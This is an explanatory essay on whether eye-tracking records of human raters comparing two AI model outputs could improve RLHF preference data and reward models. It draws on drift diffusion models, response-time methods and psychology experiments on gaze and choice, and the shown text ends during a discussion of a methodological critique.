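# Human gaze during pairwise comparison of model outputs as a signal of preference

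## What a preference label records and what an eye tracker adds

Companies that train AI models often ask people to compare two model outputs and say which is better. Each answer is a preference label, and developers use large numbers of these labels to steer models towards outputs that people like. An eye tracker can also record which output a person looked at during the comparison, for how long, and how often they switched between the two. A small number of studies, most of them published since 2024, have examined whether this gaze record reveals anything about people's preferences that the labels don't, and whether it could help developers train models or catch bad labels. Their measures come from psychology, where researchers have tracked people's eyes during simple choices for much longer.

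### From a comparison to a reward score

Suppose a prompt asks for a name for a bakery that sells only rye bread. Output A suggests "Rye and Shine" and explains that it sounds cheerful and suits a shop that opens early. Output B suggests "The Northern Loaf" and explains that rye is the bread of northern Europe. A rater sees both side by side and presses the key for A. The dataset gains one entry, which contains the prompt, the two texts and a mark on A. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so the mark doesn't mean that A is correct, or even good.

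From many thousands of such entries developers train a reward model, a model that learns to score outputs as people would. Usually they take a language model and add a small final layer that gives a single number for a prompt and an output. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those numbers to the labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

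Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two reward scores. The predicted probability depends only on their difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the other's.

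In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward difference with an implicit one, computed from how likely the language model is to produce each of the two outputs.

### What the label leaves out

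If A's score exceeds B's by 0.2, the formula gives a 55 per cent chance that a rater picks A. If the gap is 2, the chance is 88 per cent. A rater can easily pick A in both cases, and the two dataset entries then look the same, even though the first choice was close to chance.

Collecting many labels per pair recovers the difference in preference strength. A hundred raters would split about 55 to 45 on the close pair and 88 to 12 on the other. But human labels cost money (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000), and a developer who buys a hundred labels for one pair could have used ninety-nine of them on other pairs. In practice, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*, standard RLHF relies on the reward model to work out the strength of preferences by generalising across comparisons. Knowing the strength directly would help with that.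 The labels "A over C" and "A over B" alone don't show whether raters would prefer B or C. If we also know that A beats C by 2 and B by only 0.2, then B beats C by 1.8, and the formula predicts that 86 per cent of raters would prefer B to C.

A 55 to 45 split among a hundred preference labels could come from raters who hardly care, or from 55 who love a pun and 45 who can't stand it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a single score that depends on which raters the developer sampled and how the training procedure combines their comparisons, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem. Measuring how firmly each rater held a preference could in principle distinguish an indifferent group from a divided one.

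Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output is much cheaper than tracking their eyes. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and some early RLHF work used eight points. According to Lambert, developers commonly discard this detail and keep only which output was preferred. Meta did use it for Llama 2, subtracting a margin in the reward model's loss so that the model had to score two outputs further apart when the preference was stronger. It dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. This precedent is somewhat discouraging for gaze, which can at best give a noisy estimate of what those raters stated directly.

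Response time is another alternative to eye tracking, and recording it requires no extra equipment. Faster answers often indicate stronger preferences, but response times also vary with the rater and the difficulty of the text, so Kaufmann and colleagues rank them only within comparable groups, such as the answers of one rater. In their tests on synthetic data, this method matched a reward model trained on labels alone while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Because they simulated the response times, the result is better evidence about how useful information on preference strength would be than about whether real raters' response times provide it.

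### How an eye tracker turns looking into numbers

*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) defines an eye tracker as an instrument that estimates eye movements or gaze. The common kind pairs a camera with an infrared light, which makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to that reflection, and the camera records the shift. The tracker needs calibration to convert this shift into a point on the screen. *Implementing mobile eye tracking in psychological research* describes calibration as a mapping, in which the person looks at targets in known places and the software matches each place to the positions of the pupil and reflection at that moment. The person then looks at targets again so that the researchers can measure the remaining error.

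*Eye tracker calibration* lists manufacturers' accuracy figures of between 0.3 and 0.75 degrees of visual angle for 15 trackers of this type, and cautions that laboratories may get worse results. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 0.75 degrees is about 8 millimetres on the screen. An error of that size hardly matters for telling which of two side-by-side outputs a person is looking at, but it is larger than the spacing between lines of ordinary text, so it matters a good deal for telling which sentence they are looking at.

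People take in visual detail mainly during fixations, when their eyes pause on one spot, typically for a few hundred milliseconds. They take in almost nothing during saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. An eye tracker records only a stream of gaze positions, so an algorithm has to identify the fixations. The tracker used in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 250 positions a second.

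Papadopoulos and colleagues used a dispersion algorithm, which groups successive gaze positions into one fixation if they stay close together (within 1 degree, in their settings) for at least 100 milliseconds. *Introducing the kollaR package* explains that a threshold of about 1 degree fits the anatomy because the fovea, the sharp-sighted centre of the retina, covers roughly 2 degrees of the visual field. Velocity algorithms use the speed of the eye instead. *Impact of mask-wearing on emotion recognition accuracy and fixation duration*, a study of children looking at faces, applies a typical rule, counting movement at or below 30 degrees per second as a fixation if it lasts at least 60 milliseconds.

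These settings change the results. An 80-millisecond pause counts as a fixation if the minimum is 60 milliseconds, but not if it is 100. Researchers often don't report the settings. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that only nine clearly named their algorithm and only seven gave all the numerical thresholds. Fixation counts from two laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless both say how they counted.

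Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest and assign each fixation to the area where it lands. A side-by-side comparison needs only three: the prompt, output A and output B. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, warn that the size and shape of areas can alter a study's conclusions, but they say a few large areas are among the easiest for others to reproduce.

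### The measures, on ten fixations

Here is an invented record of the rater's eyes during the bakery comparison. The rater presses the key for A after 3.2 seconds. (Longer outputs would produce hundreds of fixations, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

| Fixation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | prompt | A | A | B | B | A | B | prompt | A | A |
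| Duration (ms) | 250 | 300 | 200 | 250 | 350 | 400 | 200 | 150 | 300 | 400 |

Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on one candidate output. For A it is 300 + 200 + 400 + 300 + 400 = 1,600 milliseconds, and for B it is 250 + 350 + 200 = 800 milliseconds. Definitions vary slightly. *Depressive symptoms and visual attention to others' eyes in healthy individuals* also counts time spent in saccades within an area, which would add 80 milliseconds to A and 40 to B if each saccade took 40 milliseconds.

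The dwell-time ratio is the dwell time on one candidate divided by the total dwell time on both, so 0.5 means equal time on each. For A it is 1,600 / 2,400, or 0.67. The calculation excludes the 400 milliseconds spent on the prompt.

A revisit is a return to a candidate after the eyes have left it. The rater's eyes arrive at A three times (at fixations 2, 6 and 9) and at B twice, so the rater revisits A twice and B once.

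A gaze transition is a shift of the eyes from one candidate to the other. The rater makes three here, between fixations 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7, or about 0.9 per second. The rater also moves from B to A via the prompt at fixations 7 to 9. A researcher who ignored the prompt would count that as a fourth transition, but Papadopoulos and colleagues keep shifts between the two candidates separate from shifts to and from the prompt.

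The last fixation is the candidate the rater is looking at when they respond, in this case A. In about the last second before responding, people tend to look more and more at the option they will choose, a pattern psychologists call the gaze cascade. This makes the last fixation the measure most closely tied to the act of answering.

Some of these measures only make sense when both outputs are on the screen together. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, had people read and rate two answers one after the other before choosing between them. Participants couldn't look back and forth between the answers, so the design rules out gaze transitions and the last fixation as measures. It still allows reading measures for each word, such as the length of the first fixation and the total time spent on the word.

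### Three claims about gaze

Three claims about such a record are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another.

Gaze may predict the choice. In the invented record, A got two thirds of the dwell time and the last fixation, and the person then chose it. One reason to expect such a link is the attentional drift diffusion model, in which evidence for each option builds up over time and the option the person isn't looking at counts for less. But a developer who already has the label doesn't need to predict it, so the prediction is useful only when nobody collects a label, for example when a user reads two drafts and closes the window without picking one.

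Gaze may also show which part of an output drove the choice. To find out whether the pun or the line about early opening won the rater over, a researcher would need a separate area for each, and at that scale the 8-millimetre error starts to matter. A more serious problem, which Hooge and colleagues stress, is that an eye tracker shows where someone looked but not what they saw. In search experiments, people sometimes fixate the target and keep searching. A long look at a word may mean that the word is persuasive, rare or misspelt. The absence of a look is better evidence. If a rater's eyes never came near B's last paragraph, that paragraph almost certainly did not shape the label, which a developer might want to know. To establish that a passage did shape the label, a researcher would have to alter it and see whether choices change.

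The most important claim for preference data is that gaze may indicate how strong or reliable a preference is, even when the choice is already known. Suppose two raters both pick A, but one switched between the outputs three times as often. The switching may be a sign of doubt, in which case the label deserves less trust, or it may just be how that rater reads.

### A test for information beyond the choice

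To check the claim about strength, a researcher needs an outcome to predict other than the label: the rater's stated confidence, other raters' answers, or the same rater's choice when the pair comes up again. One model predicts this outcome from the label, the two outputs and the response time, and a second model also uses the gaze measures. Gaze carries extra information if the second model predicts the outcome better on raters and pairs that neither model has seen.

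The three controls keep a gaze measure from getting credit for information available without eye tracking. Controlling for the label prevents the measure from succeeding merely by encoding which output won. Controlling for the outputs accounts for what is visible in the texts. For example, two nearly identical answers will make almost everyone look back and forth, but a reward model could detect that similarity from the texts alone. Controlling for response time is necessary because most gaze measures reflect how long the rater took. A rater who switches at the same pace for twice as long makes twice as many gaze transitions, so a raw count partly duplicates the response time.

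*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, a study of ordinary choices, comes close to this design. Participants chose between items and rated their confidence, and the researchers put the value difference between the items, the response time and the number of gaze shifts into one regression. Larger value differences went with higher confidence ($z$ = 5.5, where $z$ is now the test statistic) and longer response times with lower confidence ($z$ = −6.4). More gaze shifts still went with lower confidence after controlling for both, but the evidence was much weaker ($z$ = −2.4, p < 0.05). So the effect can remain after these controls, at least for simple items. However, the researchers had a measure of how much each item was worth to the participants, which preference datasets lack. A developer would have to use reward scores instead, and where those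 scores miss a real difference between two outputs, gaze may look more informative than it is.

The choice of outcome matters too. Confidence is the easiest to collect. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded it after every choice and compared gaze with response time as predictors of it, but they used separate models, and the test requires both predictors in the same model. Confidence is also the least compelling outcome to predict, because developers can ask raters for it instead of inferring it. Agreement with other raters is closer to what developers care about, but a rater with firm and unusual tastes will disagree with the others even when reliable.

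A repeat choice by the same rater seems the best of the three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who picked A will pick it again 55 per cent of the time if the gap in scores is 0.2, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 (assuming they don't remember their answer). Gaze that separated weak preferences from strong ones would therefore predict how often raters repeat their choices. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* offers a partial precedent. Participants made a visual judgement, looked freely at the two patches they had judged, and then judged again. The more they looked at their first choice relative to the other patch, the less often they changed their minds. The result doesn't carry over directly, because they did this looking after making a choice, whereas a rater's gaze comes before the label.

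Kaufmann and colleagues retrained their models with shuffled response times to make sure that the gains came from the signal, not the method. The same check would work for gaze: shuffling the gaze records among comparisons by the same rater with similar response times should make any real improvement disappear.

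## What decision models say gaze should reveal

Psychologists often model a choice as a process that unfolds over a second or two, and some of their models include where the person looks. If the best known of these is right, a rater who looks mostly at output A and then picks it gives weaker evidence that A is better than a rater who picks A after looking at both outputs equally. This implication comes from one parameter that the model adds to an older model that ignores gaze.

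### Choice as accumulated evidence

The drift diffusion model treats deliberation as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, and at every moment it moves by a steady amount towards the better option, plus a random amount in either direction. The person picks A if the tally reaches an upper bound first, and B if it reaches a lower bound first. The steady movement is called the drift, and it is large when one option is much better and near zero when the two are almost equal.

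Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version in which the drift is the difference in value, $r = r_A - r_B$, the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and the bounds lie at $+a$ and $-a$. The chance of picking A and the average decision time are then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

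with an average time of $a^2$ when $r$ is zero. A higher bound describes a more cautious person, who decides more slowly but more consistently. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2ar$, so the two models agree about choices. The diffusion model adds a prediction about time. With $a = 1$, the formulas give:

| Bradley-Terry score gap | Chance of picking A | Average decision time |
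|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Decision models predict that choices take longer when the options are close in value. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* (Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2016), 24 people chose between foods, music or magazines that they had rated beforehand, and they took longer when the ratings were closer.

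### Letting gaze change the drift

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed the attentional drift diffusion model. In it, the option a person is looking at counts at its full value, and the other option counts at only a fraction $\theta$ of its value. The tally $x$ changes from one millisecond to the next according to

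$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d\,(r_L - \theta r_R) + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{(eyes on the left option)}$$

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d\,(\theta r_L - r_R) + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{(eyes on the right option)}$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the values of the two options, $d$ sets the speed and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The person chooses left when the tally reaches +1 and right when it reaches −1. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model reduces to ordinary drift diffusion. If $\theta$ is 0, the person ignores whatever they aren't looking at.

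To estimate $\theta$, Krajbich and colleagues recruited 39 students who liked snack food and asked them not to eat for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They knew they would have to eat the snack they chose in one randomly selected trial. The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked it against the odd-numbered ones.

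The best group estimate of $\theta$ was 0.3. It fitted the choices and response times significantly, but only slightly, better than 0 or 1 (a log-likelihood of −3,704, against −3,710 and −3,708). However, this fit used fixation durations drawn at random from the pooled recordings, not the gaze from each trial, so it couldn't use the link between looking and choosing. The researchers tested that link more directly in the odd-numbered trials, where people chose an option more often the longer they had looked at it relative to the other. The model with $\theta$ = 0.3 reproduced this curve well (p = 0.75, where a low value means a bad fit), while the model with $\theta$ = 1, which predicts no such effect, fitted it very badly (p = 10⁻¹³). Once the researchers subtracted the influence of the ratings from the curve, the $\theta$ = 0.3 model also fitted it badly (p = 0.006), though less badly than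 the other models.

The discount varied widely between students. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted each student separately, $\theta$ averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and four of the 39 students had estimates of 1 or more, meaning no discount. The discount also appears outside food choices. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) asked 25 people which of two tilted lines was closer to a target angle, and estimated $\theta$ at 0.36.

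### What lopsided looking does to a choice

Suppose the eyes rest on the left option for a share $g$ of the looking time, so that $g$ is the dwell-time ratio for the left option. The average drift is $g$ times the first drift plus $1-g$ times the second:

$$d\,[\,r_L(g + \theta(1-g)) - r_R(\theta g + 1 - g)\,]$$

With $\theta$ = 0.3 and $g$ = 0.6, the left value gets a weight of 0.72 and the right value a weight of 0.58. If both options are worth 5, the drift is 0.7$d$ towards the left, whereas even looking would produce none. If the left option is worth 4 and the right one 5, the drift is 2.88$d$ − 2.90$d$, or −0.02$d$, compared with −0.65$d$ under even looking. A 60 to 40 split in looking therefore almost cancels the effect of the left option's lower value.

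Rearranging the expression shows where the bias comes from:

$$d\left[\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}(r_L - r_R) + (1-\theta)\left(g - \tfrac12\right)(r_L + r_R)\right]$$

The first term is the value difference, reduced somewhat. The second is the effect of looking at one option more than the other, and it grows with the combined value of the two options.

Krajbich and colleagues' estimates of the speed and noise make it easy to turn these drifts into probabilities. They put $d$ at 0.0002 per millisecond and the standard deviation of the noise at 0.02, and with those figures the chance of choosing left is simply $\sigma$ of the expression in square brackets, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The person chooses the option worth 4 over the option worth 5 about 34 per cent of the time under even looking, and 49.5 per cent of the time if they give it 60 per cent of their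 looking. (This is an approximation. It fixes the share of looking in advance and spreads it evenly over the trial, whereas in the full model a trial tends to end while the eyes are on the winner.)

### Correcting the label

A developer has the opposite problem, since they see the choice and want to infer the values. Suppose one output is worth 5 and the other 4, that either could be the better one with equal probability, and that the rater picks A. The same formula gives:

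| Share of looking at A | Chance of picking A if A is better | Chance of picking A if A is worse | Chance that A is better, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 51% | 22% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 49.5% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 92% | 51% |

A label is weaker evidence that the chosen output is better when that output got a larger share of the rater's dwell time. The rater in the bakery example spent 67 per cent of the dwell time on the output they chose, which would put the chance that it was the better one at about 59 per cent. If a rater never looked at the other output, the label is nearly worthless.

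During training, a developer could replace the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rearranged expression, using the dwell-time ratio recorded for each label. The reward model would then learn values corrected for uneven looking, and it wouldn't need gaze data to score new outputs.

Ordinary reward scores are hard to use in this correction because they have no meaningful zero, and only the difference between them counts. The correction depends on the sum of the two values, so adding ten to both would shift the expression in brackets by 1.4 at $g$ = 0.6. The sign also matters, because if both outputs are worth −5, looking longer at the left one pushes the rater towards the right one. Krajbich and colleagues left negatively rated foods out of the choices, so their data don't cover this case, but raters of model outputs must sometimes choose between two bad answers.

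An additive model would avoid the problem. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested a version in which looking at an option adds a constant $\omega$ to the drift in its favour, regardless of the option's value. The average drift is then $d[r_L - r_R + (2g-1)\omega]$, which depends only on the value difference and the share of looking time. Neither version captured all the patterns in the snack data. Their analysis suggests that part of the link between gaze and choice arises after people have privately decided. If so, that part shouldn't be corrected for.

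### If people simply look longer at what they like

The more intuitive explanation of the bakery record is that the rater looked longer at A because they liked it more. If so, the dwell-time ratio of 0.67 confirms the label, and a developer should give that label extra weight. Under the attentional model, the developer should give it less. Choosing the wrong explanation would make the training data worse, so developers can't safely use gaze in a reward model until someone establishes which one applies.

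The snack data fit the intuitive reading poorly. The students' first fixation landed on the better-rated snack about half the time, as expected by chance. Later fixations, excluding the last, which the choice cuts short, were only 6 milliseconds longer for each extra point in the snack's rating, and this difference wasn't significant. *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* (2013) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 20 people chose the more organic-looking of two objects. They looked at the chosen object for 35 per cent of the time and the other for 29 per cent, but how attractive they had earlier found the objects had no significant effect on looking time.

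Where people look may still depend on value. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out where a person should look to choose well without wasting time. The best policy is to look at options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain, and people's actual fixations fit it reasonably well. If raters follow something like this policy, some of the extra looking at A is a sign that A seemed promising, and a correction that treats all of it as accidental would be too large.

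Repeat choices could separate the two readings. Raters who picked the output they had looked at more should change their minds more often when the pair comes up again than raters who picked the one they had looked at less if the attentional model holds, and less often if looking reflects liking. But the difference may be small. In the example with values of 4 and 5, suppose raters look at both outputs equally the second time. A rater who first gave the chosen output 60 per cent of their looking would pick it again about 54 per cent of the time, while one who gave it 40 per cent would pick it again about 56 per cent of the time. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 5,000 repeated comparisons in each group.

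### What response time already provides

Developers can get some information about preference strength from a clock. Code a choice of A as $Y = 1$ and a choice of B as $Y = -1$. With $a = 1$, the two formulas of the drift diffusion model combine into

$$r_A - r_B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The value difference is the average choice divided by the average decision time. Fast, consistent choices imply a large difference.

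Decision times are most useful for distinguishing score gaps when the gaps are large, because choice probabilities then barely change. As the gap grows from 4 to 6, the chance of picking A rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, a difference that a developer would need hundreds of labels to detect, while the average decision time falls by almost a third. Between gaps of 0.2 and 2, choices are more useful, since their probabilities change a lot and decision times change rather little.

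*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a learning method on this identity. A preference-based bandit is a system that repeatedly offers a person pairs of options to choose between, and has to find their favourite within a time limit. For each pair, the method divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear model of the person's tastes to these ratios. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated people, whose parameters they had estimated from real participants in three datasets of choices and response times. In all three, the method picked the wrong favourite less often than one that used choices alone. In a separate test on synthetic problems, response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

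Averaging over repeated choices between the same two options doesn't suit preference datasets, where most pairs appear once. Sawarni and colleagues therefore pool information across pairs through the reward model. The obvious approach is to train a second model to predict the average response time $t$ for each pair, and then choose the reward difference $r$ to minimise the average of $(Y - r\,t)^2$. But any error in the predicted times then goes straight into the rewards. Their solution starts from a rough reward estimate $\tilde r$, trained on the labels alone, and minimises the average of

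$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\right)^2$$

The expression inside the brackets equals $Y - T\tilde r + t(\tilde r - r)$. The predicted time $t$ now multiplies only the gap between the rough estimate and the final one, so an error in $t$ has little effect if the rough estimate is reasonably accurate. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the error of label-only training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially.

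In one experiment with 2,000 simulated training comparisons, adding response times reduced the mean squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 with the bound at 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 with the bound at 2.5. The practical benefit was smaller. The value lost by picking the worse option in new comparisons fell by 15 and 18 per cent respectively. The method also beat training on labels alone on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of comparisons between AI-generated images.

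Like Kaufmann and colleagues, they simulated the response times, using a diffusion process that also produced the choices. Even for Pick-a-Pic, they took the "true" values from an existing reward model. A single response time is also very noisy, even if raters behave exactly as the model assumes. For equal options with $a = 1$, the average decision time is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.82, so one fast answer is weak evidence of a strong preference.

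Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to raters who disagree. Labels alone can't distinguish an indifferent pool of raters from a divided one, but in a diffusion model the indifferent pool takes longer to choose. In the table above, a score gap of 4 in either direction takes about half as long as a gap near zero. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of raters who disagree, without knowing which rater gave which label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a few labels from a new type of rater can't always adapt to that type's preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation. According to the first paper, standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although doing so would take very little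 work.

### What gaze could add to a clock

If the attentional model is right, uneven looking biases response times as well as choices. Two outputs worth 5 each, with 60 per cent of the looking on the left one, produce the same drift as a value difference of about 1.1 under even looking. A method that uses only choices and response times would infer a difference that doesn't exist, and for the outputs worth 4 and 5 it would infer a tie. In both cases, only a gaze record would reveal the error.

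Gaze could also help isolate the decision time. Response time runs from the appearance of the outputs to the key press, so it includes the time a rater takes to see and understand them. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this extra time made little difference, but they assumed it was the same for every pair. Sawarni and colleagues point out that it may depend on the text when people compare language. A long answer takes longer to read whether or not the choice is hard. An eye tracker could show roughly when a rater finished reading both outputs and began going back and forth between them, and decision time could be measured from that point.

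A third use of gaze is to detect inattention. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, because a rater who answers after 40 seconds may have spent 30 of them looking at something else. They suggest adding eye tracking to the diffusion model to monitor attention and filter out such answers. This is probably the least speculative of the three uses, since the tracker only has to detect whether someone is looking at the outputs.

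Gaze wouldn't fix every problem with response times. In Lopez-Persem and colleagues' experiment, people who generally preferred one category, such as pop over jazz, favoured items from it even when they had rated the two items equally, and chose them 357 milliseconds faster. The best explanation was that the tally started closer to that category's bound. The attentional model alone couldn't reproduce this bias. Similarly, a rater who likes bullet points might pick the bulleted answer quickly, and the speed would reflect that general preference rather than the answer's quality.

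### From snacks to long answers

The students in the snack experiment had already rated every food and could recognise each one at a glance. Krajbich and colleagues suppose that the brain identifies a familiar item's features and retrieves their learned values. A rater can't judge the value of a 400-word answer until they have read some of it, and reading takes up most of the time they spend looking at it.

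This makes the dwell-time ratio partly a measure of length. If one answer is twice as long as the other and the rater reads both at the same speed, the longer one gets a ratio of 0.67. For two answers worth 5 each, the snack estimates would predict that raters pick the longer one 76 per cent of the time just because it took longer to read. It seems unlikely that the same discount applies at every moment of a minute's reading, and correcting for gaze as if it did would penalise long answers even when raters liked their content.

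Reading also lets value drive gaze in a way that choosing between snacks doesn't. Suppose a rater reads all of A, starts on B, sees in the second sentence that B answers a different question, and stops. A gets nearly all of the dwell time. The rater stopped because B was clearly worse, so the label for A is about as reliable as a label can be. Under the attentional model, however, the label would count as weak evidence because the rater hardly looked at B.

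The model is more plausible for the stage after the rater has read both answers and is looking back at parts of each to decide between them. By then the rater has formed a value for each answer and looks between them much as a person looks between two snacks. A researcher could compute the dwell-time ratio from these later looks alone and re-estimate $\theta$, ideally for each rater, because the students differed widely. For a person with the average individual estimate of 0.52, a 60 to 40 split in favor of the worse option would offset only a little over half of its deficit in the example with values of 4 and 5.

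## Experiments on whether looking shapes a choice or follows it

Correcting a label for uneven looking makes sense only if the looking helped cause the choice, rather than following a decision already made. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities for more than twenty years, mostly by controlling what people look at and checking whether their choices change. Their experiments suggest that looking has a small influence on choice and much of the looking just before the response happens after people have decided.

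### The gaze cascade

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) discovered the gaze cascade in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*. Five people saw 19 pairs of faces, each pair matched to within 0.25 points in average attractiveness on a seven-point scale. They looked for as long as they liked (3.6 seconds on average) and pressed a key for the face they found more attractive. The researchers lined up the recordings at the key press and calculated how often people were looking at the face they went on to choose. This share started near 50 per cent, climbed in about the last second and reached 83 per cent by the key press. When they lined up the recordings at the moment the faces appeared, they found no early sign of the choice.

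Other groups of five made different judgements. The cascade was even stronger when people compared unfamiliar abstract shapes, and weaker when one face was obviously more attractive. It was also weaker and levelled off sooner when the task was to pick the rounder face or the less attractive one. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that people look longer at what they like, and that looking makes them like it more. On this account, gaze contributes most when people have little other basis for choosing.

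They also report that nine people who judged 20 pairs of faces twice, a day apart, reversed 42 of their 180 choices. The cascade had its usual shape and size in those 42 cases too. A cascade that grows as preferences weaken would be useful to a developer, but it probably wouldn't have identified these unstable choices, because it seems to accompany whichever face a person picks.

### Showing one option for longer

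To find out whether looking affects liking, Shimojo and colleagues controlled the looking. People first rated computer-generated faces, and the researchers paired faces that each person had rated about equally. The two faces then took turns on the left and right of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, while people followed them with their eyes. Afterwards they chose the more attractive face. Separate groups of 10 to 15 people did this or one of several variations:

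| Version | Chose the face shown for longer |
|---|---|
| Left and right, 2 repetitions | 51.2% |
| Left and right, 6 repetitions | 59.0% |
| Left and right, 12 repetitions | 59.2% |
| Top and bottom, 6 repetitions | 60.2% |
| Both faces in the centre, 6 repetitions | 45.8% |
| Left and right with the eyes held still, 6 repetitions | 49.8% |
| Left and right, choosing the rounder face, 6 repetitions | 51.8% |

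Only the three figures of 59 per cent or more differ significantly from 50. Longer exposure had no detectable effect when people kept their eyes still, so Shimojo and colleagues attributed the bias to gaze. But the last three versions had only ten people each and could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

*Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (Armel, Beaumel and Rangel, 2008) reports three experiments that also controlled how long people looked at each of two items. Looking longer made people 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose an appealing item, but 7 per cent less likely to choose an unappealing one. This reversal counts against the idea that looking at something simply makes people like it more. It better fits the attentional drift diffusion model, which predicts the same effect for options with negative values.

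These effects are much smaller than the model's usual estimates imply. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, a meta-analysis of consumer choices found that attention manipulations typically shift choice probabilities by about 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. With the snack estimate of $\theta$ = 0.3, the formula from the previous section predicts that someone who spends 60 per cent of their looking time on one of two snacks worth 5 each will choose it 67 per cent of the time, a shift of 17 points. Even for two snacks worth 2 each, the predicted shift is 7 points.

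Tavares and colleagues suggest that the earlier manipulations may not have shifted attention much. That explanation doesn't fit the face experiment well, since participants had to spend three quarters of their looking time on one face and still chose it only about 59 per cent of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues propose that fits of the model overestimate the influence of gaze because they count looking that followed the decision as a cause of it.

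### Prompting people at the right moment

Another method lets people look where they like but controls when they have to answer. Tavares and colleagues used it in a second experiment on tilted lines, with 20 people making 336 choices each. On every trial the computer secretly favoured one of the two lines, which appeared about 450 milliseconds before the other. Once the person had looked at the favoured line for 800 milliseconds and the other for 200, both lines disappeared and the person had to choose. In roughly three quarters of the trials that the researchers kept, people looked longer at the favoured line, for an average of 814 milliseconds against 509.

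When the two lines were equally good answers, people chose the left one 14 percentage points more often if the computer favoured it than if the computer favoured the right one, or about 7 points on either side of an even split. In the first experiment, where people looked and answered freely, an extra 300 milliseconds of looking went with an increase of about 6 points, so the two results agree well.

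Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) introduced the method with moral questions. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021), which Pärnamets co-wrote, describes the experiment. People decided, for example, whether murder is "sometimes justifiable" or "never justifiable". The computer picked one answer at random and prompted them to choose once they had looked at that answer for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250. People chose the answer the computer had picked 58 per cent of the time.

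That figure leaves out the 16 per cent of trials in which people didn't meet both thresholds within three seconds. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) objected that excluding these trials biases the sample. Suppose someone firmly believes that murder is never justifiable and stares at that answer. If the computer picked "never", a quick look at the alternative is enough to trigger the prompt, and the trial counts as a success. If it picked "sometimes", the person may not look at that answer for the required 750 milliseconds, so the trial times out and is excluded. The remaining trials would then favour the computer's answer even if looking had no influence on choice.

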